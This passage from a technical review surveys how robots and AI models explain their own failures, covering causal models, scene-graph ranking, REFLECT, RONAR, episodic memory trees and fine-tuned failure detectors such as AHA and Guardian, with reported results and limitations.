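Here $a^F$ is the action that failed, $a^{\text{cf}}$ is the best alternative in hindsight, and $\xi$ is a physical situation consistent with the failure. $A$ measures how much better the alternative would have done in that situation, and the formula averages over the possible situations. Positive regret means a different action would have helped, while zero regret means no action could have avoided the failure. *WhatIf* uses this comparison to help plan the robot's next attempt, but it would also be useful to a person. For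 a warped cube, regret would be zero, so the owner would know to replace the cube instead of adjusting the robot.

### Causes several steps back

A tower may fall when the third cube lands because the first was off centre. *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) extends its network to three successive drops, with arrows from the early offsets to the later outcomes. The robot can then attribute the collapse to the first cube even though it detects the failure only at the third.

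This version also checks each drop beforehand and moves the cube if it predicts a low chance of success. In simulation, moving the cube reduced failures with a single cube from 74% to 1.9%. But the program also predicted failure for 42% of the drops that would have succeeded. The robot can make an unnecessary correction with little trouble, but warning a person each time would soon become annoying.

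Modelling the history of a tower took 800,000 simulated trials, compared with 40,000 for modelling a single drop. The larger model eliminated about 75% of collapses, no better than the 78% eliminated by applying the single-drop model to each cube in turn. But the extra data let the robot name a cause several steps back.

### Picking out the relation that matters

The Bayesian network requires a simulator in which every condition can vary. *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (Das and Chernova, 2021) studies cases in which a robot cannot pick up an object, using a method that can handle an unfamiliar kitchen counter from a single image. A neural network, trained on simulated household images, turns the robot's view into a scene graph, which can include relations such as "underneath" and properties such as "fragile". The network predicted the right relation 84.9% of the time, but it was given the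 correct names and positions of the objects, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to work out itself.

The simplest method fills in the template "The robot could not pick up the [object] because [reasons]" with every relation that involves the object. On a crowded counter, this makes the cause hard to find among the irrelevant facts. Das and Chernova therefore trained classifiers to compare two relations at a time and judge which better describes the cause, or whether they are equally good. A relation gets a point for each comparison it wins or ties.

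Suppose a credit card is underneath a newspaper, on a table and near a vase. "Underneath the newspaper" beats each of the other two relations and gets two points. Those two tie with each other and get one point each. So the robot says that it could not pick up the card because the card is underneath the newspaper. If two relations share the top score, the explanation includes both, which allows for failures with more than one cause.

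The classifiers learn from comparisons that the researchers labelled using their knowledge of each failure, and do not test whether removing the newspaper would let the robot grasp the card. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro argue that such labels take more effort to produce than their own success-or-failure records, though they compared the methods without running an experiment. Scene graphs can also serve as input to a language model.

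### What the explanations did for non-experts

Das and Chernova first asked online participants which description of a failure they found most helpful. People preferred sentences that gave specific relations over a vaguer statement, such as "the credit card is occluded", or no explanation. That result concerns plausibility, so the main study tested whether people could identify the cause and the repair.

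The researchers recruited 93 online participants and removed three who scored perfectly before seeing any explanation, leaving 90 in six groups of 15. Each person looked at 16 images of failures without explanations and chose the causes and remedies. They then did the same for 16 new failures, with explanations that depended on their group.

One group still received nothing, and another received context-based explanations from the earlier system by Das and colleagues. The other four received either all the relations or only the top-ranked ones, from either the neural network's scene graph or a correct one. The researchers compared how much each group improved at identifying the cause.

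| Type of failure | Main result for identifying the cause |
|---|---|
| All types together | Ranked explanations beat no explanation, context-based explanations and full lists ($p < 0.001$) |
| Several spatial causes at once | Only ranked explanations from a correct scene graph gave a significant improvement |
| A property, such as being fragile | Full lists beat no explanation ($p < 0.05$), and ranked explanations beat full lists ($p < 0.001$) |

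The ranking seems to have made the difference, since full lists contained the same cause. Context-based explanations harmed people's understanding of failures that involved a property. The earlier system's vocabulary did not include such causes, so it gave a wrong one.

Choosing the right repair was sometimes harder than identifying the cause. For failures with one spatial cause, only ranked explanations from a correct scene graph significantly improved people's choice of remedy. This is good evidence that a short, specific cause helps non-experts, but the groups were small and participants chose answers about still images. For failures with several causes, the score also did not penalise people for choosing extra, wrong causes.

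### Building the model from the robot's program

Some robots run on a behaviour tree, which arranges checks and actions in a fixed order and specifies what to do when one fails. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), Love, Andriella and Alenyà derive much of the causal model from the tree, because whether a step runs depends on the result of the step before it. The designer specifies which facts each step reads or changes and how those facts affect each other.

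When a person asks why the robot did one thing and not another, the program changes one fact in the model and recalculates everything that follows from it. It keeps the change if the robot would then have done the other thing. If no single change is enough, it tries combinations. In one example, a robot giving a memory exercise ends the task because it estimates the user's frustration at 0.8. It would have repeated the sequence if the estimate had been 0.7 or lower.

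To test the method, Love and colleagues changed one fact at the start of a simulation and checked whether the explanations for the robot's new behaviour included that fact. The explanations included it in all 687 random cases where the behaviour changed, and in all 196 such cases in the memory exercise. They also gave the same information about the memory exercise to two small open language models, phi4 and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The models identified the changed fact in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. With one prompt, phi4 named a nonexistent variable in 188 of 190 explanations.

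The score was perfect partly because the causal model contained the same rules as the simulated user. The test also counted a success if the right fact appeared anywhere in the set of explanations, which averaged about ten in the memory exercise and reached 37 in one case. A person would still have to choose among them. The language models had to answer from a single long prompt, and Love and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the work into stages might improve the models' results. Both models were much smaller than the strongest models of 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current language models can do.

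Love and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate people's questions into the program's formal queries, shorten long sets of explanations and put the results into words. According to *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), some systems already give a language model information from a robot's causal model, task model and memory. Such a system can explain a computed cause fluently, but the language model may still add claims that information doesn't support.

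### Causes outside the model

All these methods can only choose among the causes in their models, and a real cause can easily be missing. In Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's follow-up, when they drew most release heights from around 1 cm instead of evenly up to 10 cm, the statistical tests found no effect of height. The diagram lost that arrow, although the physics had not changed, so a robot using this network could never explain that it had stacked a cube too high.

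A cause missing from the model can also lead to a false explanation. Suppose a robot releases a cube from 1 cm, perfectly centred, but the cube sticks to a wet gripper and falls. The network has no variable for wetness. The search in *Why did I fail?* starts with the neighbours of the failed drop and never checks the drop itself, so it would return the first neighbour with a predicted success above 0.8, and the explanation would attribute the failure to a position that was already good. Checking the failed drop first would fix this problem. If its predicted success were already high, the robot could say that nothing in its model explains the failure.

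The designer also defines success, so the robot never looks for the cause of damage that the definition leaves out, such as the spill on the laptop.

A vision-language-action model may have no tree or list of steps from which to build a causal model. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) proposes looking for the cause among the network components that produced the behaviour. It notes that existing tools for examining networks mostly establish what a component does in general, while explaining an accident requires an account of one event. A small internal error can also change the scene in front of the robot, and so its next input, which means the error may have grown by the time anything visibly goes wrong.

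## How does a language model turn a robot's records into an explanation?

A large language model has learned from ordinary text to connect a dropped pot with a failure to boil water, so a designer doesn't have to list that cause in advance, as they would for a causal model. However, a model that reads only text can't observe the kitchen. Most of the work in the systems below is describing the robot's run in text, because the model can explain only what that description contains.

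REFLECT, a system Liu and colleagues built in 2023, clearly shows each stage of turning a robot's records into an explanation, and later systems have borrowed parts of its design.

### From sensors to text

REFLECT first uses an object detector to label the objects in each camera image, and depth readings to place them in three dimensions as clouds of points. For objects that can change state, such as a fridge that opens, it crops the object from the image and uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to pick a state from a fixed list. The list for a laptop contains open, closed, on, off and broken, but not wet, so REFLECT would not record a coffee spill on the keys as a change in the laptop's state unless the spill broke it.

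Geometric rules then turn positions into relations. Two objects can be in contact if their point clouds come within 5 cm of each other. One is "inside" the other if more than half of its points lie within the other's outer shape. Objects a little further apart can be "above" or "on the left" of each other, and if no other relation fits, an object less than 10 cm away is "near". These relations form a scene graph that also includes the robot, so "inside robot gripper" is a possible relation.

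To keep the text short, the graph includes only objects that the robot's plan mentions and things related to them. If the plan mentions a desk, the graph would include a laptop on it, but probably not a rug in the hallway. REFLECT also stores each object's last observed location and assumes that nothing moves unless the robot moves it. If a child picks up the pot out of the robot's view, the text will still list it as on the counter.

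For sound, the program cuts the recording wherever it falls quiet, and gives each remaining clip $s$ a label from a prepared list $L$:

$$l^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in L} \frac{f_1(s) \cdot f_2(l)}{\lVert f_1(s) \rVert \, \lVert f_2(l) \rVert}$$

Here the networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ turn a clip and a label into vectors, and the fraction is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The formula always returns a label, so a sound missing from the list of labels gets the name of the closest sound on it.

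### Choosing what the model reads

Writing out a scene graph for every frame would be repetitive, so REFLECT keeps a frame only if the scene graph has changed, a sound has started or stopped, or a subgoal has ended. It describes each of these key frames using a template that gives the time, the robot's action, the visible objects with their states and relations, and any sound. In the boil-water example, where the robot drops the pot on the way to the stove, the first 44 seconds become 15 entries.

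The template's text is clumsy, but it contains facts that an ordinary image caption omits. For one frame, the captioning model BLIP-2 generated "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen." REFLECT's text for the same frame described an open fridge door, an apple inside a white bowl and a dark blue bowl in the gripper.

REFLECT condenses the key frames into a still shorter summary that contains only the frame at the end of each subgoal. The language model, GPT-4, receives this summary first.

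### Boiling water, prompt by prompt

REFLECT goes through the subgoals in order, giving GPT-4 each subgoal with its matching frame and asking for a "Yes" or "No".

| Subgoal | What the text records afterwards | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pot | Pot in the gripper | Yes |
| Put pot in sink | Pot in the sink, gripper empty | Yes |
| Turn on tap | Tap on, pot full, sound of running water | Yes |
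| Turn off tap | Tap off, pot full | Yes |
| Pick up pot | Pot in the gripper | Yes |
| Put pot on fourth burner | Four burners, all off, gripper empty, no pot in view | No |

Because the answer was "No," REFLECT asks GPT-4 about the robot's execution. It provides all the entries up to 00:44 and asks what happened at that time and what caused the failure. The entries show the full pot in the gripper at 00:34, then an empty gripper and the sound label "something drops" at 00:36. GPT-4 answers that the robot tried to put down a pot it was no longer holding, because it had dropped the pot eight seconds earlier.

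The entry for 00:36 also shows the pot, now empty, on a countertop, a detail GPT-4 left out. A person finishing the job would need to know where the pot is and that it needs refilling, but the prompt had asked only for a brief account of the cause.

In the example with the mismatched burners, GPT-4 answers "Yes" for every subgoal, so REFLECT prompts it about the plan. The new prompt includes the success condition, the original plan and the final state of the kitchen, but no longer includes the list of events. The plan's last two steps are to put the pot on a stove burner and to turn on a stove burner, without specifying which burner. In the final state, the pot is on the fourth burner but the second one is lit. GPT-4 identifies the mismatch and, in response to a follow-up question, gives the time 00:49, when the robot lit the burner.

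The planning prompt tells GPT-4 that every action in the plan succeeded. If an earlier check wrongly accepted a failed step, such as one where the robot dropped a pot, GPT-4 would look for a mistake in a sound plan. Liu and colleagues do not report how often a run took the wrong branch, but later work suggests that the risk is real. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) had 13 vision-language models judge whether recorded robot attempts had succeeded. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to call the attempt a success, which is the error that would send a failed run to the planning prompt. They judged images and video instead of REFLECT's text, so their accuracy does not directly indicate REFLECT's.

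### What RoboFail measured

To test the system, Liu and colleagues made a dataset called RoboFail. It has 100 simulated failures, ten for each of ten kitchen tasks, and 30 failures with a real arm in a toy kitchen. The researchers planted the faults in the simulated runs. In the real runs, a person steered the arm by remote control, following a plan and imitating a robot's mistakes.

Small groups of people voted on whether each explanation was correct by comparing it with the cause recorded in the dataset. Because the researchers had chosen the causes, agreement with the record is reasonable evidence that an explanation is faithful at the level of events. In simulation, the program also carried out a corrective plan written by GPT-4, and Liu and colleagues checked whether the task then succeeded. The table gives percentages for the simulated failures.

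| Version of the system | Execution failures: explanation correct | Execution failures: task corrected | Planning failures: explanation correct | Planning failures: task corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full REFLECT | 88.4 | 79.1 | 84.2 | 80.7 |
| Only the subgoal summary | 76.7 | 51.2 | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| One open question, no branches | 46.5 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4 condenses the sensor text itself | 55.8 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 66.7 |
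| No explanation | – | 41.9 | – | 56.1 |

The version without an explanation still received the original plan, the final state and the goal, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. One simulated robot could not put a mug in the coffee machine because a cup was already there. GPT-4 planned to move the cup first when it was given that explanation, but repeated the original plan when it was not.

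The two branches also affect the explanation. When a robot failed to fry an egg, a language model given a single open question answered that there was no egg in the gripper to put in the pan. REFLECT traced the problem back to the failed attempt to pick up the egg, and then to the closed fridge door.

The middle rows show that more correct explanations do not always lead to more successful repairs. For execution failures, the subgoal summary alone gave correct explanations far more often than the single open question did, but it led to fewer corrected tasks. This is likely because an explanation such as "the pot was not in the gripper" is true and can be voted correct, but gives a planner little information about how to correct the task. However, the difference in corrected tasks is about four cases, so chance could also explain it.

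On the real arm, REFLECT's explanations were correct for 11 of 16 execution failures (68.8%) and 11 of 14 planning failures (78.6%). Removing sound lowered the result for execution failures to 8 of 16, and replacing REFLECT's text with BLIP-2 captions lowered it to 1 of 16. A single case changes these results by six or seven percentage points, so they are enough to distinguish REFLECT from plain captions but not to rank similar systems. Liu and colleagues did not test corrections on the real arm.

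### Where the results stop

The simulated figures are optimistic because the simulator gave the program the true identity and state of every object. On the real arm the program had to detect these itself, and Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to perception errors. Performance dropped more on execution failures than on planning failures, probably because the execution question depends on a long series of frames and the planning question mainly on the last one.

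RoboFail also contains no successful runs, so it can measure how well a system explains a known failure but not how often the system would report a failure that didn't happen. Navasardyan and colleagues left RoboFail's real runs out of their main average because a model that always answered "failure" would get them all right.

REFLECT's text has no entries for grip force or joint angles, and Liu and colleagues say that the system is less effective on low-level control. It can therefore report that the robot dropped the pot, but not why. It would describe all of Pathak and Krishna's simulated slips as "dropped", whatever their cause. The owner would know to refill the pot, but not whether to tighten the grip.

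The repair step is less widely applicable than the explanation. GPT-4 wrote its corrections as a list of named actions that the simulated robot could execute, such as turning off the second burner. *FailSafe* points out that current vision-language-action models cannot directly use corrections in this form.

The choice of language model also affected the diagnosis. In one run, the robot switched on the toaster before adding the bread, and the slice ended up on top. GPT-3.5 explained only that the bread had not gone into the toaster, while GPT-4 recognized that the steps were in the wrong order. Both models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do with the same text.

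### Narrating a robot's movements

RONAR, the 2024 system from *I Can Tell What I am Doing*, adds the readings that REFLECT leaves out. It ran on Stretch, a wheeled home robot with one arm. RONAR sorts the robot's data into three streams: the environment (images and depth), the robot's internal state (joint positions, speeds and effort) and the task plan. Sensors report at different rates, so RONAR creates a frame every 0.2 seconds and fills it with each sensor's reading closest in time.

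An average run has about 1,018 such frames, far too many to narrate. RONAR selects key events from them by adding up movement since the last event $c$, and marks a new event at frame $i$ when

$$\sum_{k=c}^{i} \; \sum_{a} \left( \mathcal{N}(\lambda_k^a) + \mathcal{N}(x_k^a) \right) > 80$$

The index $a$ covers four kinds of movement: the base driving, the base turning, the camera moving and the arm moving. For each kind, $\lambda$ is how much the camera image shifts and $x$ is how far the part moves. $\mathcal{N}$ converts both into standard deviations above the average for that task and discards anything below average. RONAR also marks an event whenever the robot moves to a new step of its plan.

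An arm moving at two standard deviations above average, with everything else at or below average, would need about eight seconds to trigger an event. A brief slip adds very little toward that trigger, and a robot stopped against a chair adds nothing, because its movement is below average.

A test that compared the selected events with the times of real failures showed the drawback of this choice. A failure counted as caught if a selected event fell within 1.5 seconds of it.

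| What can trigger an event | Threshold | Frames kept per run | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame counts | 0 | 1,018 | 100% |
| Movement, images and plan steps | 5 | 251 | 74% |
| Movement, images and plan steps | 20 | 87 | 66% |
| Movement, images and plan steps (setting used) | 80 | 30 | 62% |
| Plan steps only | – | 12 | 57% |

At the setting RONAR used, 38% of failures happened between events. The movement rule adds 18 frames to those from the plan steps but catches only another 5% of failures, so most failures in this test did not come with unusual motion. A later event can still show signs of a missed failure, such as an empty gripper, but the language model gets no record of the moment of failure and lacks any information available only then.

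### Three summaries and three ways to tell them

For each key event, RONAR selects the sharpest image within a second of it and writes three summaries. The environment summary lists nearby objects with their distances and relations. The internal summary describes each part of the robot in a technical line and a plain one. For a lift joint at 54.59% of its height, the plain version is "My arm is raised to about halfway up and holding steady." The planning summary gives the task, the current step and the outcome of every step so far, so the model can connect a failure with an earlier problem.

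A language model then turns the summaries into a narration, using the earlier narrations to avoid repeating itself. The user chooses between three modes:

- Alert mode gives only what needs the user's attention.
- Info mode gives a few sentences without numbers or part names.
- Debug mode includes every value and name.

The modes serve the same purpose as the abstraction and specificity settings that Rosenthal and colleagues wrote by hand for their office robot, but they use an instruction to the language model instead of templates.

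The internal summary helps when the camera can't capture the problem. In one run, the robot's extended arm had caught on a chair that was out of view. The narration included the fact that the arm was still slightly extended while the robot was turning, along with a warning about the risk of an obstruction. The warning was correct, but it didn't explain that the arm had hit a chair.

For the evaluation, the RONAR team recorded 70 runs of four household tasks, such as putting a cup in the sink, with more than 70 failures. The team rearranged the room to provoke failures, but the robot ran on its own, unlike the arm in RoboFail. Experts compared each system's output with human-written failure reasons. All systems that needed a language model used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

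RONAR explained failures about 11% better than REFLECT and located them about equally well, though REFLECT was at somewhat of a disadvantage because the Stretch robot has no microphone and REFLECT had to run without sound. RONAR also explained failures 19% better and located them 50% better than a version of itself that used only vision. Giving GPT-4o all the raw readings without summaries produced worse explanations, by 11% when it was used as a language model and 29% when it was used as a vision-language model.

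In the test that produced these explanation scores, the model received the key event at which the failure happened, so the scores describe how well RONAR explains a failure once the selection has found the right moment. In use, the selection would miss many of those moments. The two rounds of language-model calls also made the system slow, which matters more for a running commentary than for REFLECT's account after the fact. The scores don't measure how well people find failures with RONAR's help, which the paper examines in a separate study.

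### Reading logs and images more directly

Newer vision-language models can take in images directly, which makes some of REFLECT's processing optional. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) gave a vision-language model RoboFail's visual records, along with the task and the plan the robot executed. Knowing the plan helps the model tell whether the plan or its execution was at fault when the images alone would fit either explanation. In the paper's example, the model correctly attributed a failure to a dropped pot. The aim was to group many failures by type so that a developer could find the recurring ones.

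Robots also produce text logs, which contain messages from their own software. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework that connects a robot's programs. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) uses generative AI to diagnose ROS errors. It also describes work by Scheltinga and Pek, who trained language models on ROS logs to explain navigation failures to people without technical knowledge. These logs need no object detector, and they can record a program crash that a camera would not show. But they contain only what a programmer decided to report. If a rug blocks the robot and the navigation software registers a blocked path, the log will not mention the rug.

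### Weeks of records

REFLECT and RONAR explain a single run, but an owner may ask on Friday why Tuesday's soup never got hot, and by then the robot has days of records. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) arranges these records as a tree. Raw sensor data are at the bottom, with scene graphs above them, then events, then the robot's goals. A language model summarizes groups of goals, then groups of those summaries, until a single summary covers the robot's whole history.

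When someone asks a question, the model starts with only the top of the tree. It can open a branch to read the summaries below, close it to save space, search for a phrase, or send a stored image and a question about it to a vision-language model. In the soup example, it might open Tuesday, then the cooking task, then the events in it, and find the dropped pot.

A language model processes far less text when it searches the tree than when it reads the whole history. On simulated household histories of 50 episodes, a model given the full text history at once used about a million tokens (pieces of words) per question and answered 24% of questions correctly. The tree search used about 10,000 tokens per question and answered 37% correctly. At 100 episodes, the full text was too long for the model.

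The same team tried the system on ARMAR-7, a humanoid household robot, with 3.3 hours of recordings spread over two months. With GPT-4o, the system answered 43% of 30 questions correctly and 70% at least partly. Bärmann and colleagues also traced the errors of a version that used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that 19 of its 20 imperfect answers involved a failure to find the right place in the tree. In 7 of the 20, the tree was at fault, for instance because a summary was as vague as "performed various actions". A summary like that would hide a dropped pot, since nothing in it would lead the model to check the more detailed records below.

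The simulated questions were about what the robot had done, when, and with which objects, and none were about causes. Explaining an old failure requires good recall of events, but these results do not show that the system could explain one.

### Deciding what to forget

A robot that keeps every record will eventually run out of storage. In *Learning to Forget*, the 2026 successor, Bärmann and colleagues gave each node in the tree a lifetime, such as 15 minutes for raw observations and one day for a goal. When a node expires, a language model gives it a relevance score $\alpha$, and the program extends its expiry time $\tau$:

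$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \alpha \cdot \Delta t$$

where $\Delta t$ is the default lifetime at that level. A raw observation with a score of 4 gains another hour. One with a score of 0 disappears, leaving a placeholder that covers the gap. The model assigns scores using rules in ordinary language that it learns from the user's complaints, such as always keeping the time when the robot sees the keys. Unless a rule says otherwise, the model has instructions to forget.

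This default is risky for failure explanations because no one will miss a low-level detail, such as the sound of the falling pot, until they want to know why the soup is cold. By then, the record may contain only a summary that the robot cooked. Always keeping the records from around each failed step would be an obvious safeguard, but it would work only for failures that the robot had detected.

In tests on ARMAR-7 recordings, the system was asked about something whose details had expired, told that it mattered, and later asked about a similar event. With the learned rules, the share of answers that were at least partly correct rose from 24% to 48%, and fully correct answers rose from 12% to 20%. Two other versions forgot nothing and learned no rules. One of them built its tree as events came in, as the full system does. Its fully correct answers fell from 36% in the first round to 22% in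 the second, and its answers that were at least partly correct fell from 56% to 36%. Forgetting therefore made answers less accurate before the system had any feedback, but little or not at all afterwards, and it left a tree about half the size. The other version built the whole tree from the full history when the question came. In the second round, 44% of its answers were fully correct and 52% were at least partly correct, but it used about 18,600 tokens per question, compared with 13,900 for the full system.

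Limiting what the language model writes can also keep answers close to the record. According to *Learning to Forget*, Plewnia and Asfour (2025) used a language model only to match a person's question to a known type and to generate templates, while hand-written rules looked up the facts. This approach requires some of the preparation that older template systems needed, but it gives the model fewer opportunities to make up facts.

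Bärmann and colleagues also ran the new system live on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. One user asked whether the robot had reached the fridge, and it said it had not. Asked "Why not?", it said it had never tried. When the user combined the two questions, it said that it had stopped before arriving and that its history did not contain the reason. Each question had started a separate search of the tree, so nothing kept the answers consistent. A user who heard only that the robot had never tried would have had no reason to check what was stopping it on the way to the fridge.

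## Can vision-language models be trained to spot and explain failures?

A vision-language model can examine a robot's images directly, without REFLECT's written description, but ordinary internet pictures include few robots making mistakes. Several groups have therefore fine-tuned these models by continuing their training on a smaller set of images of robot runs, each paired with a question about whether the run failed and its correct answer.

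### How to manufacture a failure

Failure examples with written explanations are scarce. Most robot datasets contain successful demonstrations because they are meant to teach robots how to do tasks. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia et al., 2025) points out that running a robot until it fails is slow and unsafe, while staging failures by hand takes a lot of labour and yields little variety. Even when a robot has failed many times, its logs may record only that the task failed, so someone has to watch each video and write down the cause.

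The common way to produce failures for training is to take a successful run in a simulator and deliberately spoil it. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2025) did this with FailGen, a program whose first version appeared in 2024. FailGen works with RLBench, a simulator that stores each task as keyframes, the poses the gripper must reach in order.

Suppose the task is to pick up a red cube. In the clean run, the gripper moves above the cube, descends until its fingers are on either side, closes them and lifts. FailGen changes only the second keyframe, shifting it by, say, 4 cm along the simulator's y axis. When the simulator runs the altered sequence, the fingers close beside the cube and the gripper rises empty. The run fails the simulator's success test, so it can serve as a failure example. With a shift of 2 mm, the gripper might still have picked up the cube, which would have made the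 run unusable as a failure example.

FailGen then arranges the images in a grid, with a row for each camera and a column for each keyframe. One template turns the task into a question, such as whether the robot succeeded at picking up the red cube and, if not, why. Another turns the shift into the answer, "No" followed by a sentence saying that the gripper was offset along the y direction. The two runs differ in only one pose, so the shift must have caused the failure. Nobody has to interpret a video, and one successful run can produce many labelled failures.

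Duan and colleagues chose seven types of failure after reviewing robot datasets and watching trained policies fail.

| Type of failure | How FailGen produces it |
|---|---|
| No grasp | Leaves out the command to close the gripper |
| Slip | Opens the gripper shortly after it has closed |
| Wrong position | Shifts a keyframe |
| Wrong rotation | Turns the gripper to the wrong angle |
| Missing rotation | Stops the gripper from turning when it should |
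| Wrong order | Rearranges the keyframes |
| Wrong object | Applies the keyframes for one object to another |

FailGen's labels are reliable, but they cover a narrow range of causes. Objects in its data slip only because the program opened the gripper, never because they were heavy or greasy. A model trained on these runs can learn to recognise a slip, but not to distinguish between the causes of slipping that Pathak and Krishna simulated.

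An injected fault may also be only part of the cause of a failure. In the door experiment by Bonin and colleagues, the hand was late and pushed too weakly in 119 attempts. They found the second cause because they classified each failure from a recording of the forces and movements. Labels based on the injected fault would have included only the timing error.

### What AHA learned

Duan and colleagues trained AHA, a vision-language model, on about 49,000 of these question-and-answer pairs, from 79 simulated tasks. To preserve its general knowledge, they also trained it on 665,000 conversations about ordinary pictures and 100,000 examples of locating objects. The version in the table below has 13 billion parameters. They updated its language model and the layers connecting it to the image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, but left the encoder unchanged.

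They tested AHA on ten unfamiliar tasks in the same simulator, on four tasks in another simulator called ManiSkill, and on real-arm failures from RoboFail. The strongest competitor was the 2024 model GPT-4o, with five worked examples in its prompt. The detection score is the share of correct yes-or-no answers. Another language model scored each explanation from 0 to 1 on how closely its meaning matched the reference answer.

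| Test set | Detection: GPT-4o | Detection: AHA | Explanation: GPT-4o | Explanation: AHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, same simulator | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Different simulator | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Real arm | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

AHA detected failures better than GPT-4o, but its explanations were hardly closer to the correct meaning. Its lead was much larger on a score that counts word sequences matching the reference answers (0.45 against 0.23 in the first test), which is unsurprising because AHA's training answers came from the same templates as the reference answers.

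The perfect detection score in the second simulator should also be treated with caution. Some general models without worked examples scored about 0.01 there, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing on a balanced set. Either those models did not answer in the expected form, or the set contained mostly failures, so that always answering "no" would score very well.

### Adding plans and real recordings

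Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboFAC*, defined failures more formally. They describe each step $i$ of a task by the gripper's position $p_i$, its orientation $q_i$, how far it closes $G_i$, the object it handles $b_i$ and the time $t_i$. A failure occurs when one of these departs from its correct value, for example

$$\tilde{p}_i = p_i + \delta p_i, \qquad \tilde{G}_i < G_i, \qquad \tilde{t}_i = t_i \pm \delta t$$

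for a misplaced gripper, a weak grasp and a badly timed action. Wrong orientation and wrong object follow the same pattern, and a skipped step makes six types in all.

The RoboFAC dataset has 9,440 failed runs and 78,623 question-and-answer pairs about videos. Simulation produced 8,960 of the failed runs, and a person steering a real arm produced the other 480. Templates couldn't supply the longer answers, so GPT-4o wrote the explanations and the suggested corrections from the video and a description of the fault. People then rated the answers for quality. A model trained on this data therefore learns the true fault from the simulator and much of its wording from GPT-4o.

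Ye and colleagues trained open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 60,000 of the simulated pairs. On four consumer graphics cards, training took 10 hours for the smaller model and 24 hours for the larger one. They report 34.1% higher accuracy than GPT-4o at analysing failures.

This advantage did not carry over to other teams' tests. When Pacaud and colleagues ran the released RoboFAC model on RoboFail's real runs, it judged 25% of executions and 5% of plans correctly. Scores this far below chance suggest that the questions did not suit the model. RoboFAC had learned from whole videos, but the new test showed images from before and after an action and also asked about written plans. Still, a household robot would need a model that can handle a change of format.

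Pacaud and colleagues trained their model, Guardian, on both simulated and real recordings. A simulator can rerun a task with one pose changed to produce a failure, but a real recording can't be rerun. For some real recordings, they therefore created failures by changing only the instruction. For example, a recording of a robot putting a carrot on a plate becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to "put the carrot in the pot". For others, they kept the instruction and replaced the final image with the first one, so that the robot appeared to have done nothing.

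I-FailSense, a 3-billion-parameter model that Pacaud and colleagues used for comparison, also learned mainly from mismatches between instructions and behaviour, in simulated and real recordings. This method requires few resources, but the altered real recordings contain no slips or missed grasps because the robot in the images did its original task correctly. In Guardian's training data, those physical failures come only from simulation.

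To create planning failures, Pacaud and colleagues altered correct plans by swapping an object or destination, reordering steps, deleting a step or inserting one that contradicted the rest. The full dataset, GuardianFail-36k, has over 36,000 examples, about half of them successes. A larger vision-language model, given the true fault, wrote step-by-step reasoning for each example. Guardian, a model with 8 billion parameters, learned to produce similar reasoning before its verdict. Training took six hours on four data-centre graphics processors.

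The mixture of data mattered. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on three real-world test sets, averaged over plans and executions where the set has both. RoboVQA includes recordings of people as well as robots, and UR5-Fail is Pacaud and colleagues' own set, recorded with a real arm and three cameras.

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
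| Simulated failures only | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Altered real recordings only | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Training on simulated failures alone barely helped and made the model considerably worse on RoboVQA. Part of the benefit of using both sources may come from having more examples, since Guardian's accuracy rose steadily with the amount of training data.

Pacaud and colleagues also retrained rival models on their data, which separates the effect of the data from that of the model. Cosmos-Reason2 is an NVIDIA model for reasoning about the physical world.

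| Model | RoboFail executions | RoboFail plans | UR5-Fail executions | UR5-Fail plans | RoboVQA executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| I-FailSense, as released | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| I-FailSense, retrained | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, retrained | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Guardian | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

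Guardian had the best or joint-best score in every column, but it never led GPT-4o by more than 6 percentage points. RoboFail has only 30 planning examples, so the difference there is a single plan. GPT-4o was also an old model when this comparison was made, and Pacaud and colleagues did not test a newer general model from a leading laboratory. The stronger argument for Guardian is that it matched or beat a much larger model while being small enough to run locally.

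Training Guardian to reason in steps improved its accuracy more than having it write out its reasoning when used. Averaged over all test sets, a version trained only on verdicts judged 78% of plans correctly, while a version trained with reasoning that gave only verdicts when tested judged 83% correctly. Writing out the reasoning during testing added one more point for plans and two for executions, but took 4.3 seconds per example instead of 0.68. For a robot checking its own work, the version that reasons only in training may be the better choice, but it would not give a person an explanation.

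### A fixed list or a free description

Fixed lists of failure types make labels easy to produce and scoring simple, but a model trained on such a list tends to describe every failure as one of the listed types. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the failures in its training data. A model trained only on their seven types has no training examples in which the product itself broke.

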